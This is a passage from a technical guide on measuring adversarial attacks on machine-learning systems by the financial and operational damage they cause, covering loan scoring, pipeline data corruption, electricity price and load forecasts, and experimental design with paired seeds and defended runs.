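| Rule-violation rate | Checking a legal or safety requirement | Harm can happen within the rules, and minor breaches count as much as grave ones |
| Harm by affected group | Deciding whom to protect or compensate | Small groups give noisy figures, and a poor stand-in for harm can hide it |

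On Pix, for example, an attack that pushed fraudulent payments into an overloaded queue could cause large losses without any rule violations, because the rules let a payment settle when its alert expires.

Harm by group matters because totals don't show how losses are spread across people. Twenty thefts of $5,000 and 500 thefts of $200 both come to $100,000, but the smaller thefts have 25 times as many victims, who may be much less able to afford them. The measure used to stand in for harm can also introduce bias. Liu and colleagues describe a model that predicted patients' future healthcare costs to choose whom to enrol in a programme of extra care. The model seemed to work equally well across racial groups when judged by costs. But Black patients typically had lower costs than white patients with similar health needs, because they faced barriers to getting care. When researchers used more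 direct measures of health, they found large racial disparities in the model's predictions. An evaluator who measured an attack on such a model by billed costs would probably understate the harm to Black patients for the same reason.

### Choosing a model by its risk of damage

An operator who has to choose among several models may not be able to run the whole pipeline with each. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, propose a shortcut. They define the risk of a model *M* as

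Risk(*M*) = *P*(*M*) × *C*

where *P*(*M*) is the probability that an attack causes damage and *C* is the size of the damage. An attack causes damage only if it changes the model's prediction and no detector, such as a human reviewer, notices. *P*(*M*) is therefore the probability that the attack succeeds, multiplied by the probability that a successful attack goes unnoticed.

To estimate the chance that an attack fools the model and goes unnoticed, the evaluator runs several attacks on each test image and keeps the smallest change that fools the model, assuming that smaller changes are harder to notice. The evaluator then assigns each of these changes a probability of going unnoticed, assigns zero to images on which every attack failed, and averages over all images. Showing every altered image to a reviewer would take too long, so Klemenc and Trittenbach suggest estimating a curve that relates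 the size of a change to its chance of going unnoticed, once for each application, and using it for every model.

They tried this with four public image classifiers and 200 images from CIFAR-10. The estimate was 0.76 for an ordinary model and 0.44, 0.43 and 0.33 for three models trained to resist attacks. Attack success rates gave a less stable ranking. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, the attack succeeded on 16% of images against Engstrom-Robust and 20% against Rice-Overfit. With a limit of 8 levels, the rates were 48% and 42%, so the order of the two models depended on a limit chosen by convention.

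The estimates are weaker evidence than they look. Klemenc and Trittenbach had no detector, so they built the curve from the average vulnerability of the same four models they were scoring. Adding a fifth model would therefore change every score, and a score of 0.33 does not mean a 33% chance of damage. With only 200 images, the difference between 0.44 and 0.43 is also too small to rank two models.

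For payments, the assumption that damage has a constant size is a bigger problem. Two models might each let through one attack in ten, but if one lets through $200 payments and the other $5,000 payments, their risks are very different. An evaluator can fix this by giving each case its own loss:

Expected damage per case = (1/*n*) × Σ *pᵢLᵢ*

Here *n* is the number of cases, *pᵢ* is the probability that an attack on case *i* succeeds unnoticed, and *Lᵢ* is the extra loss if it does.

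### Missed defaults in calm and stressed markets

The size of the damage may also depend on when the attack comes. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, tested this on 2014 and 2015 loans from LendingClub, a US lending company. The study sorted the loans by the VIX, an index of stock-market volatility, and counted values below 15 as calm and above 20 as stressed. Baviskar trained a separate model for each condition and tested each on 2,000 loans, with and without an attack that could shift every input by up to 0.1.

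Much of the study's value is that it counts missed defaults at particular thresholds, where a lender would act on the score.

| Threshold, as the study names it | Missed defaults in calm markets, before and under attack | Missed defaults in stressed markets, before and under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.9%, 2.3% | 1.6%, 5.8% |
| Conservative | 2.9%, 7.2% | 5.5%, 9.6% |
| High-risk | 4.3%, 8.6% | 7.4%, 12.1% |

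At the balanced threshold, the attack raised the miss rate nearly three times as much in stressed markets as in calm ones. Accuracy fell by about 40 points in calm markets and 38 in stressed ones, so judging the attack by accuracy would have led to the opposite conclusion. The large difference in miss rate appeared only at the balanced threshold. At the conservative threshold, the miss rate rose slightly more in calm markets, and at the high-risk threshold the two increases were close.

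The threefold difference is based on small numbers. The attack added about 5 missed defaults among the 348 defaults in the calm-market test set, and about 15 among the 364 in the stressed-market set. Three more misses in the calm-market test would have brought the ratio below two.

False alarms were far more common than missed defaults. Under attack, the model with the balanced threshold wrongly flagged about 824 good loans in calm markets and 725 in stressed ones. The stressed test had about 13 more missed defaults and 100 fewer false alarms than the calm test, so it was worse for the lender only if a missed default costs more than about eight false alarms. Baviskar notes that missed defaults usually cost more, and a ratio of eight to one may well be realistic, but the study has no cost table to check it against. It also gives no false-alarm rates without the attack, so readers can't work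 out how much damage the attack did through false alarms.

There are more serious reasons to doubt the data. Before the attack, both models had an AUC of 1.0000, so they ranked practically every defaulting loan above every good one. Nobody predicts defaults that well from a loan application. Baviskar attributes the score to features that separate the two groups cleanly and treats it as a noise-free baseline. More likely, some inputs contained information recorded after the loans had defaulted. The thresholds are also unclear. Baviskar describes the conservative one as flagging the riskiest 10% of loans and reports that it missed 2.9% of the defaults. But 17.4% of the calm loans defaulted, so a threshold that flagged only 10% would miss at least 42% of the defaults.

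Baviskar calculated "expected loss" per loan by multiplying the model's predicted probability of default by the size of the loan and the share lost in a default. This figure rose under attack from $157 to $491 in calm markets and from $162 to $482 in stressed ones, but it does not measure damage, because the attacked run used the attacked model's own predictions. If an attacker made every bad loan look safe, expected loss would fall while the lender's real losses rose.

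While this average tripled, value at risk at the 95% level barely moved, probably because it was already near its maximum. Over 17% of the loans defaulted, and a nearly perfect model would have given almost all of them scores close to 1 before the attack, so the top 5% of scores could hardly rise. Baviskar instead concludes that the attack shifted the average without affecting the tail.

Finally, the data include no outcomes for applicants whom LendingClub refused. Liu and colleagues describe such gaps as common, and a log of blocked payments has the same gap. This is a particular problem for an attack test because an attacker gains most by getting the lender to accept applications it would otherwise refuse. A lender could narrow the gap by granting a small random sample of such applications and recording the losses, much as the US tax authority has audited a random sample of taxpayers.

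## Comparing clean, attacked and defended runs

The bank in the earlier example lost $50,000 in its control run and $150,000 under attack. If it adds a defence, such as a second model that holds payments resembling past fraud, and runs the attack again, it might lose $80,000. These three figures leave out the honest payments the defence will hold in weeks when nobody attacks. To measure this effect, the bank needs a fourth run with the defence but no attack.

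### The four arms

Experimenters call each condition an arm. The bank's four arms might give these weekly losses:

| Weekly loss | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Attack | $150,000 | $80,000 |

The attack does $100,000 of damage without the defence and $20,000 with it, so the defence prevents $80,000. It also costs the bank $10,000 a week in extra holds, so its net saving in an attacked week is $70,000, the difference along the bottom row. Seven weeks without an attack cost $70,000 in extra holds, which cancels that saving, so the defence pays for itself only if attacks fill more than one week in eight.

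All four arms should have the same cases, thresholds, staffing and starting backlog, and both attacked arms should give the attacker the same budget. Both attacked arms should also start from the same fraudulent payments, but the attacker should disguise them again for the defended system, knowing about the defence, because the disguises made for the undefended system were not designed to get past it. An extra run of the defended system with the old disguises shows how much of the defence's benefit depends on the attacker not knowing about it.

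Another useful run makes random changes of the same size as the attacker's. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, did this for simulated robot controllers built around world models, which learn to predict how the surroundings respond to an action. One controller, R2-Dreamer, scored 0.93 out of 1 on ten control tasks with undisturbed camera images. Averaged over a range of strengths, random noise reduced the score to 0.82, and an attack on the controller's internal predictions reduced it to 0.42. Most of the loss therefore came from the attacker's choice of changes, and a test with noise alone would not have revealed it.

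### Sharing cases and random seeds

A simulator draws random numbers to decide, for example, when payments arrive and how long an analyst takes. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If every arm uses the same seed, a week with unusually many frauds occurs in all four arms, and most of its effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one arm's results from another's.

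For the attacked loss *A* and the control loss *C*, the variance of the difference is

Var(*A* − *C*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*C*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *C*)

Suppose the clean and attacked losses each have a standard deviation of 100. With independent seeds, their covariance is zero, so their difference has a variance of 20,000 and a standard deviation of about 141. If shared seeds produce a correlation of 0.9, the covariance is 9,000, and the variance of the difference falls to 2,000 and its standard deviation to about 45. Because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of runs, a tenth of the runs gives the same precision. Estimating the average damage to within 20 with 95% confidence then takes about 20 runs of each arm instead of about 190.

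The damage a defence prevents is harder to measure because the calculation uses all four arms. If every pair of arms has a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation is about 63, and the evaluator needs twice as many runs as for the damage alone.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured how strong these correlations can be. Sharma trained a simulated government to tax 100 households, with and without a basic income, and ran both versions on the same 22 seeds. The correlation between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the government's objective. If both versions have equal variance, pairing multiplies the effective number of runs by about 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. In this study, the multiplier would range from 3 to about 140.

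The evaluator also has to analyze the runs in pairs, by computing the difference for each seed. In one of Sharma's comparisons, basic income reduced a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. With the runs paired, the 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma treated the same 44 runs as independent, the interval ran from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

Pairing runs by seed may help less when comparing clean and attacked runs than when comparing tax policies. Sharma suggests that the correlations were high because a given seed led both governments to similar overall policies, which the basic income only adjusted. A strong attack could change the system's behavior much more and make losses more variable. If the standard deviation is 100 in the control run and 300 under attack, pairing with a correlation of 0.9 multiplies the effective number of runs by only 2.2. Pairing gains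 nothing if the correlation is zero and makes the estimate less precise if it is negative. A few trial runs are enough to check roughly whether pairing helps.

Using the same seed does not guarantee that the runs stay matched. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in disease simulations, most of which take every random number from a single sequence. Once one run uses a number that the other does not, every later number may serve a different purpose. In a payment simulator, one additional alert could use up the number that would have set the next payment's arrival time, and from then on the two runs would have different customers. This noise can make a vaccine appear to increase illness in a disease model, and it could make a harmful attack look helpful in an attack test.

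Klein and colleagues solve this by giving each kind of decision its own sequence of random numbers and moving that sequence to a known position at every time step. Each simulated person also has a fixed place in the sequence, so adding a person does not change the numbers everyone else receives. In some applications, this reduced the number of runs needed for a given precision more than tenfold. The remaining differences between runs come from the change under study, and they include any real cases in which an attack reduces the loss.

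Fixing a random seed doesn't make human analysts' decisions repeatable. If the same analyst reviews a case in all four arms, memory of the first review will affect the other three. The arms can still share cases, but the evaluator should assign reviewers at random and expect a smaller gain from pairing.

### What zero failures show

A defended system may get through every attacked run without a failure. If the true chance of failure is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

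*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 10 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 26%. A system that fails in a quarter of attacks has about a one-in-18 chance of getting through ten runs without a failure. The bound is 9.5% after 30 failure-free runs and drops below 1% only at 299. For more than about 30 runs, 3/*n* is a good approximation. Zhang and colleagues averaged each attack result over 20 seeds, which is reasonable for an average score. However, a controller that never failed in 20 runs could have a failure rate of 14%. The same arithmetic applies to the stop-sign runs in the section on driving systems.

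The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of failure, that the runs are independent, and that the evaluator would notice any failure. Independence is easy to misjudge. A mail provider might test three malware files with ten seeds each and count 30 runs. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the file, the provider has effectively tested three cases, and the upper bound is 63%.

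The bound also applies only to the tested attack on cases like those in the test. Real attackers do not pick their methods at random from the evaluator's list, so 299 failed attempts with one method provide little evidence about another.

In a matched comparison of two arms on a yes-or-no outcome, only pairs with different results provide evidence about the defence. If malware runs in four of ten attempts without the defence and in none of the matched attempts with it, there are four such pairs. A useless defence would come out ahead in all four about one time in 16, so the result is encouraging but weaker evidence than the raw counts suggest.

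### Optimising the attack against the outcome

All these calculations assume a given attack. If the test attack targets only the model, some of the attacker's effort will go into errors that later steps correct or that do no harm, and the evaluator will underestimate the damage. The choice of target can also change which system looks better. The ranking of Farhat's knapsack models reversed when the attack targeted regret instead of prediction error.

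Early work on this problem concerned the steps before the model, where vision systems usually crop, resize or compress the image. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, attacked an image classifier using only its answers to queries. They measured distortion, the average size of the change needed to fool the classifier, so a lower number means a stronger attack. A standard attack needed a distortion of 3.7 against the classifier alone and 28.5 when a step such as resizing or compression came first. Extensive tuning and longer attacks did not close the gap. From these results alone, someone could mistake ordinary resizing for a good defence.

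The researchers then worked out which preprocessing the system used, often with only a few hundred queries, and adapted the attack to it. If the system crops away the border of an image, for instance, they left the border alone. Conference slides by Sitawarin and colleagues give the distortion for five kinds of preprocessing:

| Step before the classifier | Attack that ignores the step | Attack that accounts for it |
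|---|---|---|
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Rounding pixel values to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 33.8 | 12.6 |

The first four rows fit the paper's claim that the adapted attacks work as well as attacks on the model alone. With neural compression, however, the attacker still needed more than three times the distortion. The compression may have offered some real protection, or the adapted attack may have had room to improve.

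A step before the model can also make the whole system easier to attack than the model alone. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) treats the scaling step and the classifier as a single target. The attack chooses a change to the small image the classifier receives, then finds a change to the large image that produces it. With the same number of queries, it fooled the system using smaller changes than an attack on the classifier alone.

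They also tried five defences other researchers had designed for the scaling step. All five stopped the attacks they were meant for, which hide a different picture inside a large image. But with four of them in place, the combined attack still did better than the attack on the bare classifier. Only a filter that picked pixels at random prevented this. A team using any of the other four would have wrongly declared its scaling step safe if it had tested only against scaling attacks.

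### SAVAGE and the search through a whole pipeline

More recent work also includes data cleaning and training in the search. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVAGE, a program that looks for the errors in training data that most reduce a chosen score. It needs no knowledge of the pipeline's internals. It corrupts the data, runs the pipeline, scores the resulting model and uses that score to choose what to try next.

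The search has two levels. The outer level chooses which columns determine the rows to corrupt. It starts with single columns, keeps the most harmful ones and tries adding other columns to them. For each choice, the inner level tunes settings such as the range of values and the share of matching rows to corrupt. The user can limit the total share of corrupted rows and exclude implausible patterns.

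In a dataset of 905 people, SAVAGE deleted values for people who had diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. The researchers measured the effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed cases and false alarms. When SAVAGE could delete values in at most 10% of rows, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and with a 30% limit it fell to 0.36. Patterns that other researchers had designed by hand, which did not use the diagnosis to decide which values went missing, left F1 at 0.88 and 0.87.

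Zhu and colleagues also compared SAVAGE with two established poisoning attacks. The pipeline cleaned census data automatically and trained a simple model to predict who earned more than $50,000. The table gives the model's AUC, averaged over five seeds.

| Corruption limit | Worst of 100 random corruptions | BackGrad | GradCancel | SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
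| 30% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Random corruption did almost no harm, even at 50%, so testing with only random errors would have been badly misleading. The advantage over the other attacks is large at 10% but nearly disappears at 50%. The 10% limit matters more in practice, because few attackers could alter half of a training set unnoticed.

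It is less clear whether SAVAGE's advantage came from searching through the whole pipeline. SAVAGE also chose rows by their characteristics, while the other attacks chose them at random, and Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to this. They also found that patterns tuned on one cleaning method transferred well to two others, with AUC within 0.01 of a direct search. Reusing patterns saves computing time, but the result suggests that the exact pipeline made little difference in those cases. Running the same search with and without the cleaning step would separate the two explanations.

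AUC and F1 measure the model's performance, but the method could also evaluate outcomes, because the search can try to worsen any numeric metric. An evaluator could add the decision threshold and the review queue to the pipeline and replace AUC with money lost.

Searching for an attack is harder when the outcome is all-or-nothing. If every early attempt ends without a collision, the results don't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. The evaluator can guide the search with an intermediate measure, such as the smallest distance to another car, and still judge the final attack by collisions. Since a search through a slow, noisy pipeline may fail to find the worst attack, it makes sense to run a good model-level attack too and report whichever does more damage.

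Searching for the most harmful attack also exaggerates its measured damage. Suppose 100 attacks have no effect on the average loss, and each is measured on 20 paired runs whose differences in loss have a standard deviation of 45. Each estimate has a standard error of about 10, so if the errors are independent, the most harmful-looking attack will appear to add about 25 to the loss. Choosing the attack on one set of cases and seeds and measuring its damage on another avoids this bias.

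SAVAGE scores its candidates on the test set, and the paper describes no separate set of cases for checking the best one. This could inflate the results somewhat, though probably not enough to explain a fall from 0.85 to 0.58. In a different experiment, patterns found on a 1% sample of 3.2 million mortgage applications did about as much harm on the full data, which is some reassurance. The search took under 20 minutes on the sample, compared with an estimated 17.8 hours on all the applications.

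### The share of loss that a defence restores

Evaluators often want one number for how well a defence works. Zhang and colleagues use the share of the lost performance that it restores:

Rec = (*R*def − *R*atk) / (*R*clean − *R*atk)

*R*clean is performance without attack or defence, *R*atk is performance under attack, and *R*def is performance under attack with the defence. A score of 1 means the defence restores performance to its clean level, and 0 means it makes no difference. The formula also works with losses instead of performance, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. For the bank, it gives (80,000 − 150,000) / (50,000 − 150,000) = 0.7.

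"Recovery" here refers to a comparison between runs under different conditions, not to the time a system takes to return to normal. The section on damage that outlasts the model's recovery covers recovery time.

Zhang and colleagues used the score to test three ways of cleaning up camera images before a controller received them. JPEG compression and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, restored the most when the attacker ignored the defence. Both did worse when the attacker took the defence into account, a drop the researchers call the adaptive gap. Adding random noise had a smaller gap only because it restored little to begin with, so the gap alone does not measure a defence's quality.

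A negative score means that the defence made the attacked system perform even worse, which sometimes happened with random noise. The defences restored the least performance on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filtering blurred the thin pole that the controller needed to detect. Averaging scores from such tasks with scores from easier ones would hide the harm, so an evaluator should list negative scores separately.

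The formula does not use the loss measured with the defence on and no attack. For example, one defence might cost nothing in quiet weeks but let an attack do $30,000 of damage. Another might block the attack completely but raise the loss to $80,000 every week. Both reduce the bank's attacked loss to $80,000 and score 0.7, but in a year with one attacked week, the second costs the bank about $1.5 million more.

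The score also becomes unstable when the attack has little effect. If an attack adds only $1,000 to the loss and the defended run costs $2,000 more than the undefended one, the score is −2. Averaging this with nine scores of 0.9 gives a mean of only 0.61, even though little money was at stake. If the attack reduces the loss, the denominator is negative, and a defence that reduces the loss further gets a negative score.

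Zhang and colleagues average the score over attack strengths, tasks and models, so a weak attack counts as much as a strong one. Dividing the total restored losses by the total damage avoids this, provided the losses are in the same units. The evaluator can also set a minimum amount of damage before the test and omit the ratio when the damage is below it, but still report the losses in all four arms.

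## Testing forecasts that feed scheduling and purchasing decisions

Suppose a factory must buy one unit of electricity tomorrow, in either of two hours. The true prices will be 40 and 60, but the factory must choose the hour using a forecast. An attack that changes the forecast to 10 and 30 makes it wrong by 30 in each hour. The factory still buys in the first hour, so the attack costs it nothing. An attack that changes the forecast to 51 and 49 makes it wrong by only 11 in each hour, but the factory now buys in the second hour and pays 20 more.

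Ranking these two attacks by forecast error puts them in the wrong order. But once the true prices are known, anyone can calculate what each decision cost, often with just a replay test.

### The replay procedure

1. Collect recorded inputs for a period the model did not train on, along with the true values it was trying to forecast.
2. Run the forecast on the unchanged inputs, solve the scheduling or purchasing problem with it, and calculate what the decision would have cost at the true values. This is the control run.
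3. Change the inputs within the attacker's limits and run the forecast again.
4. Solve the same problem with the attacked forecast.
5. Calculate the cost of the new decision at the true values and subtract the cost of the control run.
6. Calculate the cost of a decision that needs no forecast, such as producing at a constant rate.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong because the optimiser also returns a cost, which it calculates from the attacked forecast. After the second attack in the example, the optimiser would return a cost of 49 for a purchase that costs 60. Baviskar's "expected loss" had the same flaw.

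Step 6 shows when the operator would do better to switch the model off. Adding a run with perfect foresight also gives the decision regret. The evaluator can pair the clean and attacked runs because they cover the same days. Each day's schedule is a single decision, so 30 days of hourly prices give about 30 cases, not 720.

The evaluator should add up the damage over the whole period. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022), which used data from the Texas grid, reports that attacks raised generation costs overall but lowered them in some hours. The most vulnerable hours fell mainly between 11:00 and 19:00, when consumption was high. Testing only those hours would have exaggerated the average damage.

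### An attack on electricity prices

Some factories save money by shifting production to hours when electricity is cheap, a practice called demand response. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) tests how tampering with the price forecast affects these savings.

Their price model was a small convolutional neural network, which applies the same filters across different parts of its input. It predicted all 24 of the next day's hourly prices on the German market from the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, solar power, and onshore and offshore wind power. They trained it on data from 2023 and 2024, except November 2024, which they kept for the test.

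Both of their attacks were evasion attacks with full access to the model. Each changed the inputs in ten small steps, using the model's gradients to choose the direction. An "attack rate" limited how far any input could move, with a rate of 1 corresponding to roughly one standard deviation. The untargeted attack pushed the predicted prices as far as it could from the original forecast. The mirror attack pulled them towards an upside-down, exaggerated copy of the day's price curve:

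target price = daily mean − 3 × (original forecast − daily mean)

If the mean is 50, an hour with a forecast of 40 gets a target of 80, and an hour with a forecast of 60 gets a target of 20. After each attack, Kortmann and Cramer removed negative values and any solar power at night, since anyone would notice those. They judged from plots of the altered inputs that a person might miss an attack with a rate of up to 0.1. At a rate of 0.5, the wind forecasts contained obvious jumps.

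The optimiser then scheduled a simulated plant that used 1 MW on average and had to produce a fixed amount each day. The plant could reduce its power to half the normal level or raise it 5% to 50% above normal, depending on its spare capacity. A tank held three hours' production and had to be half full at the start and end of each day. The optimiser chose the schedule with the lowest cost at the forecast prices. Kortmann and Cramer then calculated that schedule's cost at the true prices and compared it with the cost of running at a constant 1 MW.

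Without an attack, demand response cut the electricity bill by 3.2% for the plant with 5% spare capacity and by 8.3% for the plant with 50%.

The untargeted attack moved the forecast two to three times as far as the mirror attack did, but it caused less economic damage. Under the untargeted attack, every plant kept 90% to 95% of its savings at rates up to 0.1 and more than 70% at 0.5. Under the mirror attack, the plants kept about 90% at a rate of 0.1. At 0.5, the savings were gone, and the plants with the most spare capacity paid as much as they would have at constant production.

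(The "two to three times" compares the attacked forecast with the clean one, not with the true prices. It measures how far the attack moved the forecast, which need not equal the accuracy lost.)

They also applied the mirror attack to models of four industrial processes that use electricity to drive chemical reactions. The table gives totals for November 2024, and the last column can be calculated from the others.

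| Process | Savings without attack | Extra cost at rate 0.1 | Extra cost at rate 0.5 | Share of savings kept at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 | 25% |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 | 11% |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 | −32% |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 | 12% |

At a rate of 0.1, all four kept 93% to 96% of their savings. At 0.5, the aluminium plant would have paid €96,500 more than if it had ignored the forecast and run at a constant rate.

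### Why the larger error did less damage

The plant's schedule is the solution to a linear programme, a problem in which both the cost and the constraints are weighted sums of the decisions. Let *Pₜ* be the forecast price in hour *t* and *pₜ* the power the plant uses then. The simulated plant has to use a fixed total *E* over the day. If an attack adds the same amount *k* to every price, the forecast cost becomes

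Σ (*Pₜ* + *k*) *pₜ* = Σ *Pₜpₜ* + *kE*

The added term *kE* is the same for every schedule, so the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest. The forecast of 10 and 30 in the two-hour example was harmless because it was the true prices minus 30. The untargeted attack tended to shift the whole price curve up or down in this way. The mirror attack barely changed the daily mean but changed which hours looked cheap.

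Kortmann and Cramer explain the result slightly differently, noting that multiplying every price by the same factor does not change the best schedule. This is true for any positive factor, but a shift adds the same amount to every price. That has no effect on the best schedule when total electricity use is fixed, but it can change the schedule when the total varies. Three of the four industrial processes are less efficient at some power levels, so moving production between hours changes their total electricity use. If every hour looks more expensive, wasting electricity does too, and the schedule may change even though the ranking of hours by price stays the same. A factory that could cut its output on expensive days would be even more exposed.

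The linear programme also helps explain why spare capacity made little difference to the share of savings that survived. If a plant must use two units in total over two hours with true prices of 40 and 60, it pays 100 at constant production. If it can move half a unit between the hours, it pays 90 with a good forecast and 110 with one that reverses the order of the prices. If it can move only a twentieth of a unit, it pays 99 or 101. The more flexible plant gains or loses ten times as much, but in both cases the attack turns the saving into an equal loss. In the experiment the pattern held only approximately, and at attack rates above 0.25 the more flexible plants kept a slightly smaller share of their savings.

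Kortmann and Cramer checked their explanation by measuring how much the attacks changed the set of variables that defines the optimal schedule. As they expected, the mirror attack changed more of the set than the untargeted attack did. This result is reasonable evidence for the mechanism, but the size of the change would be a poor measure of damage, because swapping two hours with nearly equal prices changes the schedule and costs almost nothing.

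When the strongest mirror attack was repeated for every month of 2024, demand response still saved money in summer but brought almost no benefit in winter. In summer, solar power shapes the price curve so strongly that the attack could not invert it. Savings were also larger in summer, so the same loss in euros would have taken a smaller share of them. Testing only July would therefore make the attack look much less harmful than testing only November.

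### Looking for a more damaging attack

Kortmann and Cramer conclude that demand response is largely robust to attacks of reasonable size. Their evidence shows only that it withstood two particular attacks on one type of price model. They set the limit of 0.1 by looking at plots, without testing a detector or asking plant operators. An automatic comparison with a second supplier's wind forecast might catch smaller changes. However, the mirror attack is only a rule of thumb, and they acknowledge that a better-designed attack might raise costs more.

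A better attack is hard to compute because small changes to the forecast usually don't change the decision. In the two-hour example, the factory pays 40 as long as the first hour is forecast to be cheaper, and 60 once the second is. The cost is constant except at that jump, so its gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker which way to change the forecast.

An evaluator can try several target curves, such as one that swaps the cheapest and most expensive hours and another that moves the evening peak. The evaluator solves the schedule for each attacked forecast and keeps the forecast whose schedule costs the most at the clean forecast's prices, since the attacker doesn't know the true prices yet. The evaluator must still calculate the damage using the true prices.

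Some systems, like those Farhat attacked, train the forecast and the optimiser together. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023), a survey of such methods, says that evasion attacks do not apply to them straightforwardly because these attacks are designed for classifiers with a finite set of outputs. That seems too narrow, as attacks on forecasts of continuous quantities already existed by then. The survey also describes poisoning attacks that worked against these systems but took a lot of computing. Attacks designed for systems with a separate forecast and optimiser also worked on systems that train the two together, so an evaluator with limited computing power could start with those attacks.

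### Forecasts of electricity demand

A wrong demand forecast can make a factory's plan impossible to carry out, so the evaluator has to specify what the operator does in that case. Errors in a price forecast make the plan more expensive but still feasible.

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, included this in an early test on a simulated grid with Swiss demand data. A day ahead, the operator used the forecast and a 3% reserve to decide which of seven generators to switch on. The next day, the operator divided the true demand among those generators and, if they could not meet it, disconnected some customers (load shedding).

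The attacker altered only the temperature forecasts, which operators usually get from outside services, and did not know the model's parameters. In one version of the attack, the attacker trained a copy of the model on the same historical data. In the other, the attacker queried the real model to estimate its gradients. Temperature changes of at most 4°F raised the model's mean forecast error from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%.

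The effect on the grid depended on the direction of the error. When the attacker raised the forecast, the operator switched on unneeded generators. On some days, the extra cost was four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. The paper appears to compare a day's extra cost with one hour's normal cost, in which case the day's operating cost rose by about a fifth.

When the attacker lowered the forecast, the grid ran short of power. Over ten weeks, it shed load on 27% of days under the copied-model attack and 31% under the query attack, which also produced larger forecast errors. But generators failed to keep up with rapid rises in demand on 90% of days under the copied-model attack and 86% under the query attack, so the attack with smaller errors was slightly more harmful on that measure. These frequencies cover only attacked forecasts, and some of the failures might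 have happened without an attack.

A second paper from the same group, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), included the missing comparison for load shedding. It simulated 122 days on a standard test network with 14 nodes. No load shedding occurred with clean forecasts. An attacker who knew the network's layout and could change the temperature data by 5°F caused it on more than 100 days. Falsifying the forecast at a single node caused it on more than 40. The network had over one and a half times the capacity it needed at the yearly peak, but the attack led the operator to leave too much of that capacity switched off.

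In both simulations, the operator fixed the list of running generators a day ahead. Real operators can often start some generators at short notice when demand exceeds the forecast, so these frequencies are probably too high for a well-run grid. A replay test should include such corrections, with their cost and the time they take.

An attack can also make a plan fail without changing its most visible part. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated the recovery of a local grid after a blackout. The grid was split into four sections, each with its own power sources, and a program planned the order in which each section would reconnect its customers. Attacked demand forecasts led to exactly the same order as clean ones, but the plan based on the attacked forecasts failed in three of the four sections when the researchers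 checked it against the true demand.

The plan also fixed the output of most of the power sources. The remaining sources had to make up any difference between forecast and true demand, and after the first stage they could change their output only gradually. In one section, a difference of 21 kW did no harm in the first stage, but a difference of 22 kW out of about 2,800 was more than these sources could handle in the second.

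Attacks of the same type left one section unharmed and the other three with 1%, 22% and 81% of their demand unserved. Altering four weather values was enough to cause the 81% loss. An operator who saw the shortage coming might leave a few customers disconnected and carry on, so 81% is probably the loss if everyone follows the plan rigidly.

Chao and colleagues combine loss and effort in one index by dividing the share of unserved demand by the number of altered inputs. Their attack on the worst-hit section scores about 17 times as high on this index as a standard attack, which altered 72 values and left 86% of demand unserved. But they searched for the smallest number of changes only for their own attack and fixed the standard attack at 72. Reporting the loss and the number of changes separately is safer.

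### Forecasts that set stock levels

With stock, the difference between accuracy and cost shows up even when nobody attacks. If a shop orders *Q* units and customers want *D*, a common way to calculate its cost is

cost = *h* × max(*Q* − *D*, 0) + *b* × max(*D* − *Q*, 0)

Here *h* is the cost of each unsold unit and *b* the cost of each missing one. Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this formula to compare seven forecasting methods on Walmart food sales in California. With *h* at 1 and *b* at 5, the method with the smallest root-mean-square error (2.207) cost 3.704 a day, while another with a slightly larger error (2.260) cost 3.674, a difference of less than 1%. With *b* at 2, the more accurate of the two also cost less. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) similarly reports that, for simulated spare parts, the most accurate models did not necessarily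 have the lowest total cost.

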